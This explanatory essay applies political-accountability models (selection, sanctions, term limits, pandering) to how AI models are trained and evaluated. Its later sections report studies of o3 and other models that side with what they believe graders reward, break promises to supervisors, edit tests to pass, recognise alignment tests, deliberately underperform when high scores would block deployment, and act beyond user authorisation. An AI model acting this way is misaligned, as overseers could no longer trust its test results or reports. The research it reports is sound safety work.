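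Ferejohn's model suggests making office more valuable so that voters can demand more. Duggan and Martinelli (2019), in *Electoral Accountability and Responsive Democracy*, find a limit to this advice. As office becomes very valuable, even the worst politicians in their model imitate good ones (under some extra conditions), and nearly every incumbent wins re-election. Voters get strong performance before the election but learn almost nothing from it about which politicians are good. If too much of a policy does harm, as with economic stimulus, politicians may also overdo it to prove their ability.

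Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that a term limit makes office less valuable, so incumbents have less reason to hide their own preferences. Voters can then more easily remove those who disagree with them. A two-term limit can therefore leave voters better off overall, even though it weakens incumbents' incentive to please them.

### When selection succeeds in the long run

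The models above last for two terms or assume that voters know how the parties differ. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model elections that repeat forever, with voters who have to learn whom to trust. In each period, voters see the incumbent's record and either keep him or replace him with a newcomer. Good politicians always work. Opportunists value office but dislike effort, and results are only a noisy sign of effort. Voters consider only the current period, which Kartik and colleagues defend as a description of a large electorate that can't coordinate on complicated long-term strategies.

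The outcome depends on whether the threat of replacement could be enough to make opportunists work all the time. Suppose each period in office is worth 1, effort costs κ, and the result shows correctly whether the politician worked with probability *p*. Constant effort is possible only if the politician's discount factor δ satisfies

δ ≥ κ / (*p* − (1 − *p*)(1 − κ)).

If effort lowers a politician's payoff by 0.5 and results are right 80% of the time, the discount factor δ must be at least 0.71, which a moderately patient politician would meet. If results are right only 60% of the time, δ would have to be at least 1.25. A discount factor can't exceed 1, so opportunists will sometimes shirk whatever voters do.

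Kartik and colleagues prove that voters are certain to get permanent effort eventually if and only if constant effort from the start is impossible. When opportunists can't be kept working, newcomers are a risk, so voters keep any incumbent whose reputation is high enough. Every good politician has some chance of reaching that level and staying there. Voters replace opportunists as poor results reveal them, until a good politician stays in office for good.

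Finding a politician who stays permanently can take a long time. If 10% of newcomers are good and each of those has a 20% chance of staying permanently, voters will go through 50 politicians on average before one does. The process still works when good politicians are rare and nearly every opportunist shirks on arrival, as long as voters lose little by replacing an incumbent. They dismiss an incumbent once they are sure enough that he is an opportunist who will shirk, because a newcomer is then the better choice, even if he is unlikely to perform well.

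When constant effort is possible, the result depends on what voters and politicians expect of each other. In one equilibrium, everyone works from the start. Good politicians and opportunists then behave identically, so voters don't learn which is which and don't need to. In another, voters replace incumbents who have a better reputation than a newcomer.

Voters can rationally replace an incumbent who is more likely to be good than a newcomer. Suppose an incumbent has a 60% chance of being good, but voters expect him to shirk if he is an opportunist, so the chance that he will work is 60%. If half of newcomers are good and the opportunists among them work half of the time, the chance that a newcomer will work is 75%. Voters therefore choose the newcomer, and an opportunistic incumbent, who expects to lose office soon anyway, has little reason to work. In this equilibrium every politician eventually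 loses office, including the good ones, and some shirking continues forever.

In the earlier model by Acharya and colleagues, a politician with a job for life stops working, whereas here the politician who stays for good is one who works even without the threat of removal. This result depends on good politicians existing, since without them there is always an equilibrium in which everyone shirks. It also assumes that incumbents never retire or die. If they do, voters must search again, but a good politician still governs nearly all the time if such departures are rare enough. Kartik and colleagues could not establish whether selection still succeeds when a single voter plans for the long term.

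The model extends to company boards that can dismiss a chief executive, patients who can change health-care providers, and politicians who can replace civil servants. In the last case, the unfavourable equilibrium would be a civil service in which frequent dismissals leave civil servants no reason to build a reputation.

### The case for relying on selection

Mansbridge, a political theorist, argues that voters and scholars rely too much on punishment. *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* (2008) describes an alternative for cases where a candidate already wants what voters want. If the candidate also has a verifiable reputation for competence and honesty, voters can choose that person and then do little monitoring. The more likely candidates and voters are to share goals, the more it makes sense for voters to put their effort into selection rather than monitoring.

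In her account, selection has the greatest advantage when representatives are hard to monitor and need flexibility to make decisions that nobody can foresee. Voters can't write a rule in advance for an unexpected war or financial crisis, but they can choose someone whose judgement seems sound. In a 2011 article, Mansbridge calls such representatives "gyroscopic", because they rely on their own judgement and respond relatively little to sanctions. They still have to account for themselves by explaining their reasons and discussing them with constituents.

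Ashworth's model gives this view some support, because it shows that voters can learn more about politicians when incentives are weaker, provided effort and ability are substitutes. The view's weak point is its reliance on a verifiable reputation. A candidate who only pretends to share voters' goals has a strong incentive to build one, and voters who have stopped monitoring are slow to find out. Mansbridge doesn't propose to abolish sanctions. According to *Measuring Representation*, which discusses her argument critically, she accepts that sanctions and selection are always mixed and wants selection to have an equal role.

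### Evidence from term limits

Term limits let researchers compare politicians who can run again with politicians who can't. Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, did this for US governors from 1950 to 1986. *Lecture 12 Politicians II*, a set of course slides, gives the regression they used:

*P*ₛₜ = ζₛ + ψₜ + γ*T*ₛₜ + α*Z*ₛₜ + εₛₜ.

*P* is a policy such as the level of taxes in state *s* and year *t*. *T* is 1 if the governor can't run again and 0 otherwise, and γ is the effect of the term limit. ζ and ψ remove lasting differences between states and changes that affect every state in the same year, and *Z* covers other influences such as state income.

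Besley and Case found that taxes, spending and other policies changed under a binding term limit if the governor was a Democrat. In states with limits, this produced a cycle in fiscal policy that lowered state income whenever the limit applied. This suggests that the prospect of another election had restrained governors, though it is hard to explain by incentives alone why the effect depended on party.

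The comparison has a deeper problem. In a state with a two-term limit, every governor who can't run again has already won re-election, so this group has lost an incentive but has also passed a selection test. Aruoba and colleagues write average performance as

first term = baseline + discipline,

second term = baseline + selection − mimicking.

If discipline adds 10 points, selection adds 12, and mimicking takes away 2, performance is the same in both terms. A researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that elections had no effect.

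*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separated these effects by using differences in states' term limits. Some states have allowed governors only one term, others two, and others any number. First-term governors have all won one election, so differences between those who can run again and those who can't reflect incentives. To measure competence, the paper compared first-term and second-term governors who can't run again, since they have the same incentives.

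Both comparisons favoured elections. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under those who couldn't. The same was true under re-elected governors compared with first-term ones. Aruoba and colleagues report that the study could not reject the hypothesis that the two effects were equally large. But re-elected governors have also had four more years of practice, so the competence effect isn't due only to voters choosing well.

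The findings help explain why the difference between term-limited and other governors had seemed to disappear over time. As states replaced one-term limits with two-term limits, more of the governors who couldn't run again had already won re-election, and their greater competence offset their weaker incentives.

Aruoba and colleagues estimated the separate effects of punishing bad performance and choosing good agents by fitting their model to job approval ratings of governors in states with two-term limits. A simple comparison of monthly ratings showed little difference between terms: first-term governors were 0.7 points more popular than second-term governors, with a standard error of 2.3. But among governors who won re-election, ratings were 5.8 points higher in the first term than in the second.

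The fitted model implies much larger hidden effects. It estimates that 52% of governors are good. Of the rest, 27% work hard in their first term because they could win a second, which raises the share of all governors working hard by 13 percentage points. Allowing a second term improves voters' welfare by 4.2% compared with a one-term limit. About two-thirds of this gain comes from discipline. The rest comes from selection, whose benefit is about 30% smaller than it would be if bad governors didn't mimic good ones.

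Voters' welfare would rise by a further 6.8% if every bad governor worked hard in the first term, even though voters would then learn nothing about who was good. For these governors, the gain in effort matters much more than the lost information. Better information alone would do little. Even if voters could see effort perfectly, only 42% of bad governors would work hard, because chance also affects elections and on average favours incumbents.

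These numbers depend on a model with only two types of governor and two levels of effort. They are also based on approval as the measure of performance, so a governor who became popular without governing well would count as a success. The study of US mayors mentioned earlier found effects in the same direction, which makes the overall pattern more believable than the exact percentages.

Audits in Brazil provide a measure of corruption that doesn't depend on a mayor's popularity. The federal government chose municipalities by lottery and sent auditors to check how they had spent federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports to compare first-term mayors, who could run again, with second-term mayors, who couldn't. First-term mayors misappropriated 27% less.

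The lottery chose which towns the auditors visited, but mayors weren't randomly assigned to first or second terms. To account for selection, Ferraz and Finan also compared second-term mayors with first-term mayors who later won re-election. Since both groups were able to win twice, Ferraz and Finan attributed the difference mainly to discipline. Aruoba and colleagues point out that eventual winners probably try harder than other first-term mayors, so the estimate may not apply to all first-term mayors.

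Aruoba and colleagues describe two occasions when members of the Argentine Congress were randomly assigned longer or shorter terms. Those with longer terms worked harder, apparently because they had more time to benefit from their work, so judging politicians more often would not always make them work harder. In Italy, higher pay for mayors improved performance mostly by attracting more competent candidates, so even a reward for holding office can work largely through selection.

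### Blaming incumbents for chance events

Voters can neither punish nor select well if they hold politicians responsible for luck. In the best-known example, sharks killed four people off the coast of New Jersey in July 1916, and holidaymakers abandoned the beach resorts. President Woodrow Wilson stood for re-election that November. In work later included in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels compared his vote in each of the state's counties with his vote in 1912. They estimated that he lost about three percentage points in the beach counties because of the attacks. Since no president could have prevented the attacks, they concluded that voters punish incumbents blindly for hard times.

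Fowler and Hall challenged Achen and Bartels's New Jersey finding in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018). They collected data on every recorded fatal shark attack in US history and county results for presidential elections from 1872 to 2012, and found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey estimate also became smaller and less certain when they analysed the data in other reasonable ways. When they applied the original method to elections in states without shark attacks, it often produced apparent effects there too. Achen and Bartels stood by their finding and replied that such tests don't account for the political circumstances of each election.

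Fowler and Hall have the stronger case on the shark attacks. New Jersey has only four beach counties, and they are close together and depend on similar businesses, so any other local change in 1916 could look like the effect of the attacks. But their result doesn't show that luck generally has no effect on votes. Glaeser and Ponzetto (2017), in *Fundamental Errors in the Voting Booth*, cite economists' findings that both politicians and business leaders are rewarded for good luck.

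Voters aren't always making a mistake when they respond to chance events. Suppose nearly every mayor copes in a calm year, but in a flood 70% of good mayors cope and only 30% of bad ones do. If half of mayors are good, one who fails in a flood has a 30% chance of being good, so voters do better with a newcomer. Half of incumbents would then lose office after a flood, even though voters don't blame them for the flood itself. This defence works for disasters that a mayor can prepare for or respond to, including through disaster spending, but it is much less convincing when voters punish a president for shark attacks.

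Even real errors by voters can have benefits. Glaeser and Ponzetto study voters who overestimate how much politicians' behaviour reflects character rather than circumstances. These voters re-elect politicians who behave well because they see good behaviour as proof of a lasting quality, and this gives politicians a stronger reason to behave well. They also choose worse leaders, because they misjudge what the behaviour reveals. Correcting the error could therefore improve selection but weaken discipline. *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters*, by Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita, reaches a similar conclusion about voter information and rationality in general. Politicians adapt to better-informed voters, sometimes by choosing worse policies and sometimes by acting in ways that reveal less about themselves.

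## Agents changed by a signal and agents that work for it

A politician adapts to voters because she expects their verdict and wants it to be favourable, but a learned agent can be shaped by approval without expecting or wanting it. After a user rejects the budget papers, the training program changes the assistant's parameters even if nothing in the assistant represents the user, the click or the reward.

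The politician has an incentive, because she acts now for the sake of a verdict she expects later. A reinforced agent acts as it does because past verdicts changed it, and it need not expect future ones. Both can be true of the same agent, such as an employee whose habits come from years of praise and who also wants more of it. Philosophers who use reinforcement learning to model people face the same ambiguity. In a set of slides, de Font Reaulx describes two competing demands on reward, that it provide a signal for updating the agent and that it be something the agent tries to achieve.

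### Three tests

Suppose training on users' verdicts has led the office assistant to check every figure and write a full agenda. Its behaviour in three situations would help show whether it works for those verdicts.

| Situation | Agent with reinforced habits only | Agent that works for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will ever judge the papers | Still checks the figures | Has lost its reason to check them |
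| The agent learns that users now accept only short agendas, but has had no new training | Still writes full agendas | Switches to short ones at once |
| The agent plans its work | Considers the calendar and the figures | Also considers what the user will look at |

The first test had a mixed result for the state legislators who could no longer run for office, since they worked less but didn't stop working.

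Each test can mislead. In the first, a habit may lapse in an unjudged setting only because the setting is unfamiliar. In the second, an assistant whose goal is to help users would also switch to short agendas, since the new rule is evidence that users like them. This test is therefore informative only when what the judge rewards differs from what the user wants. In the third, what a model writes about its judge may not affect its actions, and it may act on thoughts about the judge that it never writes down.

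### Turner's argument

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that trained agents don't generally aim at reward. He reasoned from policy-gradient training, in which reward makes the choices that preceded it more likely. Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing rubbish and bins at the time, so the updates strengthen the computations that deal with them. The robot may later learn that the button causes the updates, but no update has trained it to aim at getting the button pressed. If it already aims at a tidy room, it has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of tidying.

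Training favours agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argued that this doesn't mean it favours agents that want reward, because the same reasoning supports other motives equally well. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking the goal, seeking red objects and seeking reward equally. Similarly, evolution favoured organisms that passed on their genes, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to pass on as many genes as possible.

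He also rejected arguments based on proofs that reinforcement learning finds the highest-reward policy. These proofs generally require the agent to explore very widely, but a robot in the real world can't try everything and may never try the actions that would teach it to seize the button.

### A model that already knows about reward

One objection is that the training algorithm doesn't determine what kind of agent it produces. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of Turner's essay, cites the pseudonymous writer gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. For example, policy-gradient training could produce a network that runs its own planning procedure to look for reward. This possibility shows that Turner's conclusion doesn't follow from the algorithm alone, but it doesn't show that such networks are common.

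A stronger objection is that an agent may already have a concept of reward before training starts. Turner's robot has none when it first picks up rubbish, but a language model has already learned about graders, tests and reinforcement learning from text, so some of its early attempts may include thoughts about them.

Suppose that in 1% of its attempts, a model considers what the grader will check. Those attempts pass 60% of the time, and the others pass 50% of the time. If a developer repeatedly trains the model to imitate its accepted attempts, each round multiplies the odds that it thinks about the grader by 1.2. After 20 rounds, it thinks about the grader in about 28% of its attempts. If the share had started at zero, it would have stayed there, which is close to Turner's original account.

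Training on varied tasks could strengthen this effect, because a habit of working out what the grader rewards can help with meetings, code and mathematics, while a habit of checking invitations helps only with meetings.

Turner has since accepted that he overlooked the effect of pre-training, and he now thinks the direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022. He still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it by itself. He distinguishes changing the reward signal from finding an unintended way to score well, and says nearly all observed reward hacking is the second kind. In Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), which he cites in support, a model rewarded for progressively worse forms of gaming went on to alter its own reward function in well under 1% of trials.

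But a model can work for a judge's approval without tampering with the reward signal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a reward model, a program that scores a test or a monitor that watches a deployed model. Evidence of reward-seeking in this broader sense doesn't refute Turner's narrower prediction.

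### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research ran a version of the second test. They avoided telling the model directly what the grader rewarded, because models often recognise such a statement as a test. One model reasoned that it should follow the users' preference because graders would reward that choice.

Instead, the researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one version, the documents said that the grader rewarded a certain coding style and that users preferred the opposite. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. If *R* is the share of answers in that style, the measure is

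*R*(grader rewards it, users dislike it) − *R*(grader penalises it, users like it).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. The styles were neutral, such as single or double quotation marks. Other versions set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law.

The researchers trained three models to check the method: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please. But on three other tests, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the model did lean more towards users than the original model had.

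Averaged over 14 coding tests, later copies of OpenAI's o3 model sided with the grader more strongly than earlier ones. The four copies tested were saved at different points in a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and uncertain on the other two. When the documents set users, leadership and the law against each other, the results changed much less from copy to copy, which makes it less likely that later copies had merely become more responsive to authority in general.

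The method was also applied to honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish a coding task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
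| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Changing the documents multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 for the early copy and about 68 for the late one. A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late copy already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so most of the difference came from its keeping the promise far more often after reading that the grader rewarded honesty.

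Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect. Two models had learned to pass coding tasks by editing the tests. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' tricks, so the models had probably learned something broader than those tricks.

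This is the best evidence so far that reinforcement can produce an agent with an incentive. But the trend comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The method also can't show why a model follows the grader. The model may value approval for its own sake, or it may want to avoid further modification.

### Reasoning about judges and tests

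The written reasoning of these models is evidence for the same conclusion. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses "metagaming" to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that the task doesn't mention. In one example, a model told not to use code for a calculation decided to obey because someone might see that it had run the code. In another, a model decided it could lie because nobody could check, and then considered whether there was a hidden evaluation.

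Over part of o3's capability training, which included no alignment tasks, the share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It never made this remark on capability tests, but metagaming in general became more common on both kinds of test. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, because metagaming also rose on a task where the reasoning stayed roughly the same length. The model also searched its working environment for a grader more often.

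The released o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like an alignment test, and OpenAI's post reports that this influenced how often it misbehaved. A good test result may therefore be a poor guide to how a model behaves when it doesn't expect a test. But on several alignment tests, the late copy often reasoned about its judges and still misbehaved at a high rate, partly because a model can guess wrongly what its judge rewards.

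Later alignment training had mixed effects, as a comparison of the late copy with the released model shows.

| Test | Metagaming, late copy | Metagaming, released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| High scores block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |

On the log task, misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model became honest or learned to stop writing about its judges. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the same research, reports that some of the alignment training at least doubled awareness of being tested.

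In ordinary use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled conversations inside OpenAI with its coding agent, Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. These figures cover only what the models wrote down. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. METR, which evaluates AI models, judged in August 2026 that agents involved in a July security incident were mainly trying to understand how a scorer worked.

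### Habits that persist against the user's wishes

The online essay *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that much of the bad behaviour users see is a reflex left over from training. It distinguishes these "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". For example, a coding model may keep overstating its success after the user objects, even though it readily agrees that the user dislikes this. An agent trying to please the user, or even just to appear to have done so, would stop.

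In the comments on the essay, a researcher who worked on the o3 experiments objected that models do adapt to what they think a grader rewards. The essay's author replied that he already accepted this, and that which behaviour appears depends on the setting. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how common each behaviour is. The o3 experiments used coding tasks and artificial dilemmas, where a model has good reason to suspect it is being graded, while the essay relies heavily on its author's use of the models for everyday work.

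The distinction affects how a developer can correct the assistant. If the assistant overstates its success from habit, telling it about a new rule will do little, and the developer has to train it again. If it overstates its success to win approval, a believable announcement that users now check every claim could work immediately, but only while the assistant expects them to check.

### Which of several equally rewarded policies training favours

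Verdicts can't distinguish an assistant that wants correct papers from one that wants approval if both always produce the same papers. In a 2025 post for Redwood Research, Mallen and Shlegeris argue that we should expect AI systems to have patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. Wanting to do the task, to get reward or to have influence after training can each lead to such behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that motives with nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results in deployment. It also concedes that the behavioural selection model leaves out how an AI system's own reflection might change its motives.

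Besides how common each motive was at the start, simplicity may help decide which one training favours. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, study an idealised learner that spreads its belief over all possible settings of a network's parameters and updates it after each episode. After *n* episodes, its preference for a group of similar policies depends mainly on

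*nG* + λ log *n*,

where a lower total is better. *G* is the regret, the average reward the policy loses compared with the best one. λ measures complexity, and is lower when more of the nearby parameter settings work almost as well.

If two policies have equal regret, the learner prefers the simpler one, and this preference strengthens as *n* grows. The learner can also prefer a simpler policy to a better one for a while. Suppose the better policy earns 0.1 more reward per episode but its λ is 10 higher. The learner then prefers the simpler policy until about 650 episodes. If the difference in reward is only 0.01, it switches at about 9,100 episodes.

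Elliott and colleagues looked for this pattern in a simulated mouse searching for cheese on a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse first learned to move up or left at random. It then learned to head for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way, and finally to go straight to the cheese. Across 23 runs, estimated complexity averaged about 31, 107 and 562 in these three stages.

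When the cheese was always in the corner, the second and third policies both earned the maximum reward, though their estimated complexities were about 103 and 246. A developer who tested the mouse only with cheese in the corner couldn't have told from its success whether it was seeking the cheese or the corner.

Applying the theory to language models is speculative. Elliott and colleagues say that the link between their idealised learner and actual training remains an open problem, and their main theorem assumes that an optimal policy almost always gets the best possible reward. The theory also leaves open whether working for a judge is simpler than caring about the task. A single rule, "do what the grader rewards", might replace thousands of separate habits, but the agent would need an accurate model of many graders to follow it. The o3 results suggest that extensive training on varied tasks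 can favour that rule, at least when the model already has a concept of a grader at the start.

### Keeping or discarding a whole model

Developers also judge whole models. A company tests a finished model and decides whether to release it, keep the current one in use or continue training. This is a coarse verdict on a wide range of behaviour, much like a vote on an officeholder's whole term.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes did more than its users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and telling users what it had done. The Free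 Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, and calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Jain said that the model had nonetheless improved on "model laziness", the tendency to slack off when a task becomes hard. OpenAI had to choose between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised action. A reward for finished jobs could encourage both persistence and unauthorised action, since an agent that never stops to ask permission may finish more jobs.

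The decision was clearly selection, because OpenAI compared a candidate model with the one it would replace and kept the one it trusted more, much as Fearon expects voters to do. The comparison with elections does not appear in any of these news reports. OpenAI also has better information than voters, because it can run the same tests on both models before deciding which to deploy.

Selection works less well if models recognise the tests. Suppose half of a company's candidate models are sound and pass 90% of the time, while the unsound ones pass 30%. A pass then raises the chance that a model is sound from 50% to 75%. If unsound models recognise the tests half the time, and pass as often as sound ones when they do, a pass raises that chance only to 60%. Voters lose information in the same way when bad politicians imitate good ones before an election.

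The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra could also act as a sanction, but only on those who expected it and cared about it. Shelving a model doesn't change its parameters, so the decision could have influenced Astra only beforehand, and only if the model had foreseen it and wanted to be released. The reports give no evidence of either. OpenAI's staff are easier to sanction, because a team that expects an unsafe model to be shelved has a reason to build a safer one.

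There is some evidence that models can respond to the threat of being withheld from deployment. In the o3 test where high scores would block deployment, the model deliberately underperformed in 1.7% of samples late in its capability training and in 10.8% after release. According to OpenAI's post, the released model appeared to be at least partly motivated by the consequences for its deployment or capabilities. In this small share of cases, the threat worked as a sanction, but it led the model to hide its ability.

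A shelved model can also return, unlike most of the officeholders in Ferejohn's model. The company can train it further on the kinds of task it failed and test it again, so the decision to keep or discard it becomes reinforcement again. The model may then do better because it has learned to stay within its authority, or only because it has learned what the tests look like, so the company needs new tests that the additional training didn't cover.

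## When approval departs from results

Approval departs from results when the behaviour that gets the best verdict isn't the one that serves the principal best. The judge may see too little, like the user who doesn't notice last year's budget figure in the papers. The judge may also prefer what pleases, like a user who gives a thumbs up to praise for a weak business plan. Giving the judge the missing facts helps tell these causes apart. The first user would reject the papers once someone pointed out the figure, while the second might still prefer the praise after reading a sound criticism of the plan.

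### Leaders who choose the popular policy

*Leadership and Pandering* (Canes-Wrone, Herron and Shotts, 2001) defines pandering as carrying out a policy that voters think is best for them when the policymaker knows that another would be better. Snyder (2011) gives the example of Earl Warren, governor of California. In 1950, facing a difficult re-election, Warren proposed that all state employees swear they were not Communists. Seven months earlier he had denounced a similar demand on university teachers. According to Shotts, Warren's later writings show he knew that the oath violated the spirit of the First Amendment and would probably not work.

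In the 2001 model, a leader chooses between a popular and an unpopular policy and has private information about which will work. Some leaders have better information than others, and voters want to keep the better-informed ones. As an example with new figures, suppose voters think there is a 60% chance that their city needs a new road and a 40% chance that it needs a storm drain. The mayor gets a private report on which one the city needs. Half of all mayors are able, and their reports are always right. The other mayors' reports are right 80% of the time.

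Suppose a less able mayor's report recommends the drain. The probability that the report is right is 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. If voters assume that every mayor follows the report, they will draw these conclusions:

| What voters know at the election | Chance that the mayor is able |
|---|---|
| Mayor built the road, result unknown | 52% |
| Mayor built the drain, result unknown | 48% |
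| The choice was right | 56% |
| The choice was wrong | 0% |

If a challenger has a 50% chance of being able, voters will keep a mayor who built the road unless they learn it was a mistake, and one who built the drain only if they learn it was right. If there is a 25% chance that they learn the result in time, this mayor has an 82% chance of re-election after building the road and an 18% chance after building the drain. A mayor who cares enough about office builds the road, despite believing it is probably the wrong choice. For a less able mayor, the road remains the safer choice unless the chance that voters learn the result is above 69%.

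Not every less able mayor can do this in equilibrium. If they all built the road while able mayors still followed their reports, only able mayors would build drains, and voters would keep any mayor who built them.

Pandering also depends on a close race. If the challenger has a 40% chance of being able, voters keep the mayor unless they learn that the choice was wrong. If the challenger's chance is 54%, they keep the mayor only if they learn that the choice was right. In both cases the mayor's best choice is the drain, the policy more likely to succeed.

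Canes-Wrone and Shotts later examined 235 presidential budget proposals from 1972 to 1999. According to Newswise, they found that presidents with approval ratings well above or below average were the most likely to take unpopular positions. This fits the model, but unpopular positions may also lower a president's rating, which could explain part of the pattern.

A mayor who is far behind may even choose an unpopular policy that is probably wrong, which Canes-Wrone and colleagues call fake leadership. Suppose the report recommends the road, and a less able mayor is therefore 86% sure the road is right. Voters have a 10% chance of learning whether the road was the right choice, but a 70% chance of learning whether the drain was, because a storm will test it. If the mayor can win only when voters learn that the choice was right, the chance of re-election is 8.6% with the road and 10% with the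 drain.

Politicians don't always pander less when voters are better informed. Snyder describes a 2010 model by Ashworth and Shotts in which unbiased journalists sometimes make mistakes. A mayor who favours the drain may build the road anyway, for fear that journalists will wrongly condemn the drain. Journalists who criticise a mayor only when the evidence is overwhelming can remove that fear, so a press that seems too deferential sometimes leads to better policy.

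### When unaccountable officials do better

Maskin and Tirole (2004), in *The Politician and the Judge*, ask when voters would do better with an official they can't remove. In their model, a community faces two decisions, one after the other. Voters think the popular option has probability *p* of being right. An official knows which option is right, but shares the voters' aims only with probability *c*. A "judge" makes both decisions without facing re-election, while a "politician" faces an election after the first.

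If *p* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, the model gives these results:

| Who decides | Formula | Expected number of right decisions out of two |
|---|---|---|
| Voters, by referendum | 2*p* | 1.20 |
| Judge | 2*c* | 1.60 |
| Politician who always panders | *p* + *c* | 1.40 |
| Politician who cares more about policy than office | *c*(1 + *c* + 2*p*(1 − *c*)) | 1.63 |
| Politician who expects voters to learn the result in time | 1 + *c* | 1.80 |

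A politician who always panders decides the first question as voters would and the second as a judge would. Her total therefore falls between those of a referendum and a judge, and voters could do better by choosing one of those two systems. If *c* were only 0.55, a referendum would beat both the judge and the politician.

The results depend on *q*, the probability that voters learn before the election whether the first decision was right. Let *m* be the value of staying in office, relative to the value an official gets from choosing her preferred policy now. Universal pandering can persist only if *m*(1 − 2*q*) is above 1. If *mq* is above 1, officials can choose the right option the first time, whatever their own preferences. With *m* equal to 2, universal pandering requires *q* to be below 25%, and officials reliably choose well when *q* is above 50%. Between 25% and 50%, officials who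 don't share the voters' aims sometimes act as if they did, which benefits voters.

Maskin and Tirole conclude that unaccountable officials are most useful when voters know little about the right answer, when finding it is expensive, and when results take a long time to appear. A politician who intends to pander has little reason to pay for an expert study, though she may pay for an opinion poll. They also favour unaccountable officials when the majority is very likely to do serious harm to a minority. But voters can't remove an unaccountable official, such as a judge, who doesn't share their aims, so Maskin and Tirole recommend giving these officials less discretion.

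There is evidence that US workers file more employment-discrimination charges in states where judges face re-election. This is consistent with elected judges making more popular decisions, but it doesn't show which judges decide cases correctly.

### Disaster relief and preparedness

The popular policy on disaster spending may not be the most useful one. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal spending with county results in US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million on preparedness, such as flood control.

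They found that voters rewarded relief spending. Raising it from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points. They separately estimated that if relief spending rose by 1% across the whole country, each extra vote would cost about $27,000. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, but each dollar reduced damage by an estimated $7.37 over the next election cycle, and by about $15 in total after discounting future savings. These are averages for projects the government chose to fund, so additional projects might save less.

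Voters didn't reward projects even when they started and finished within one term. This counts against the explanation that voters fail to reward a flood barrier because it may be useful only after the president who paid for it has left office. Healy and Malhotra found better support for the idea that voters respond to money they receive themselves. Direct payments to individuals won votes, while collective relief, such as grants to clear debris, did not. Voters also can't see the damage that a barrier prevented, and the study had no data on how much news coverage each kind of spending received.

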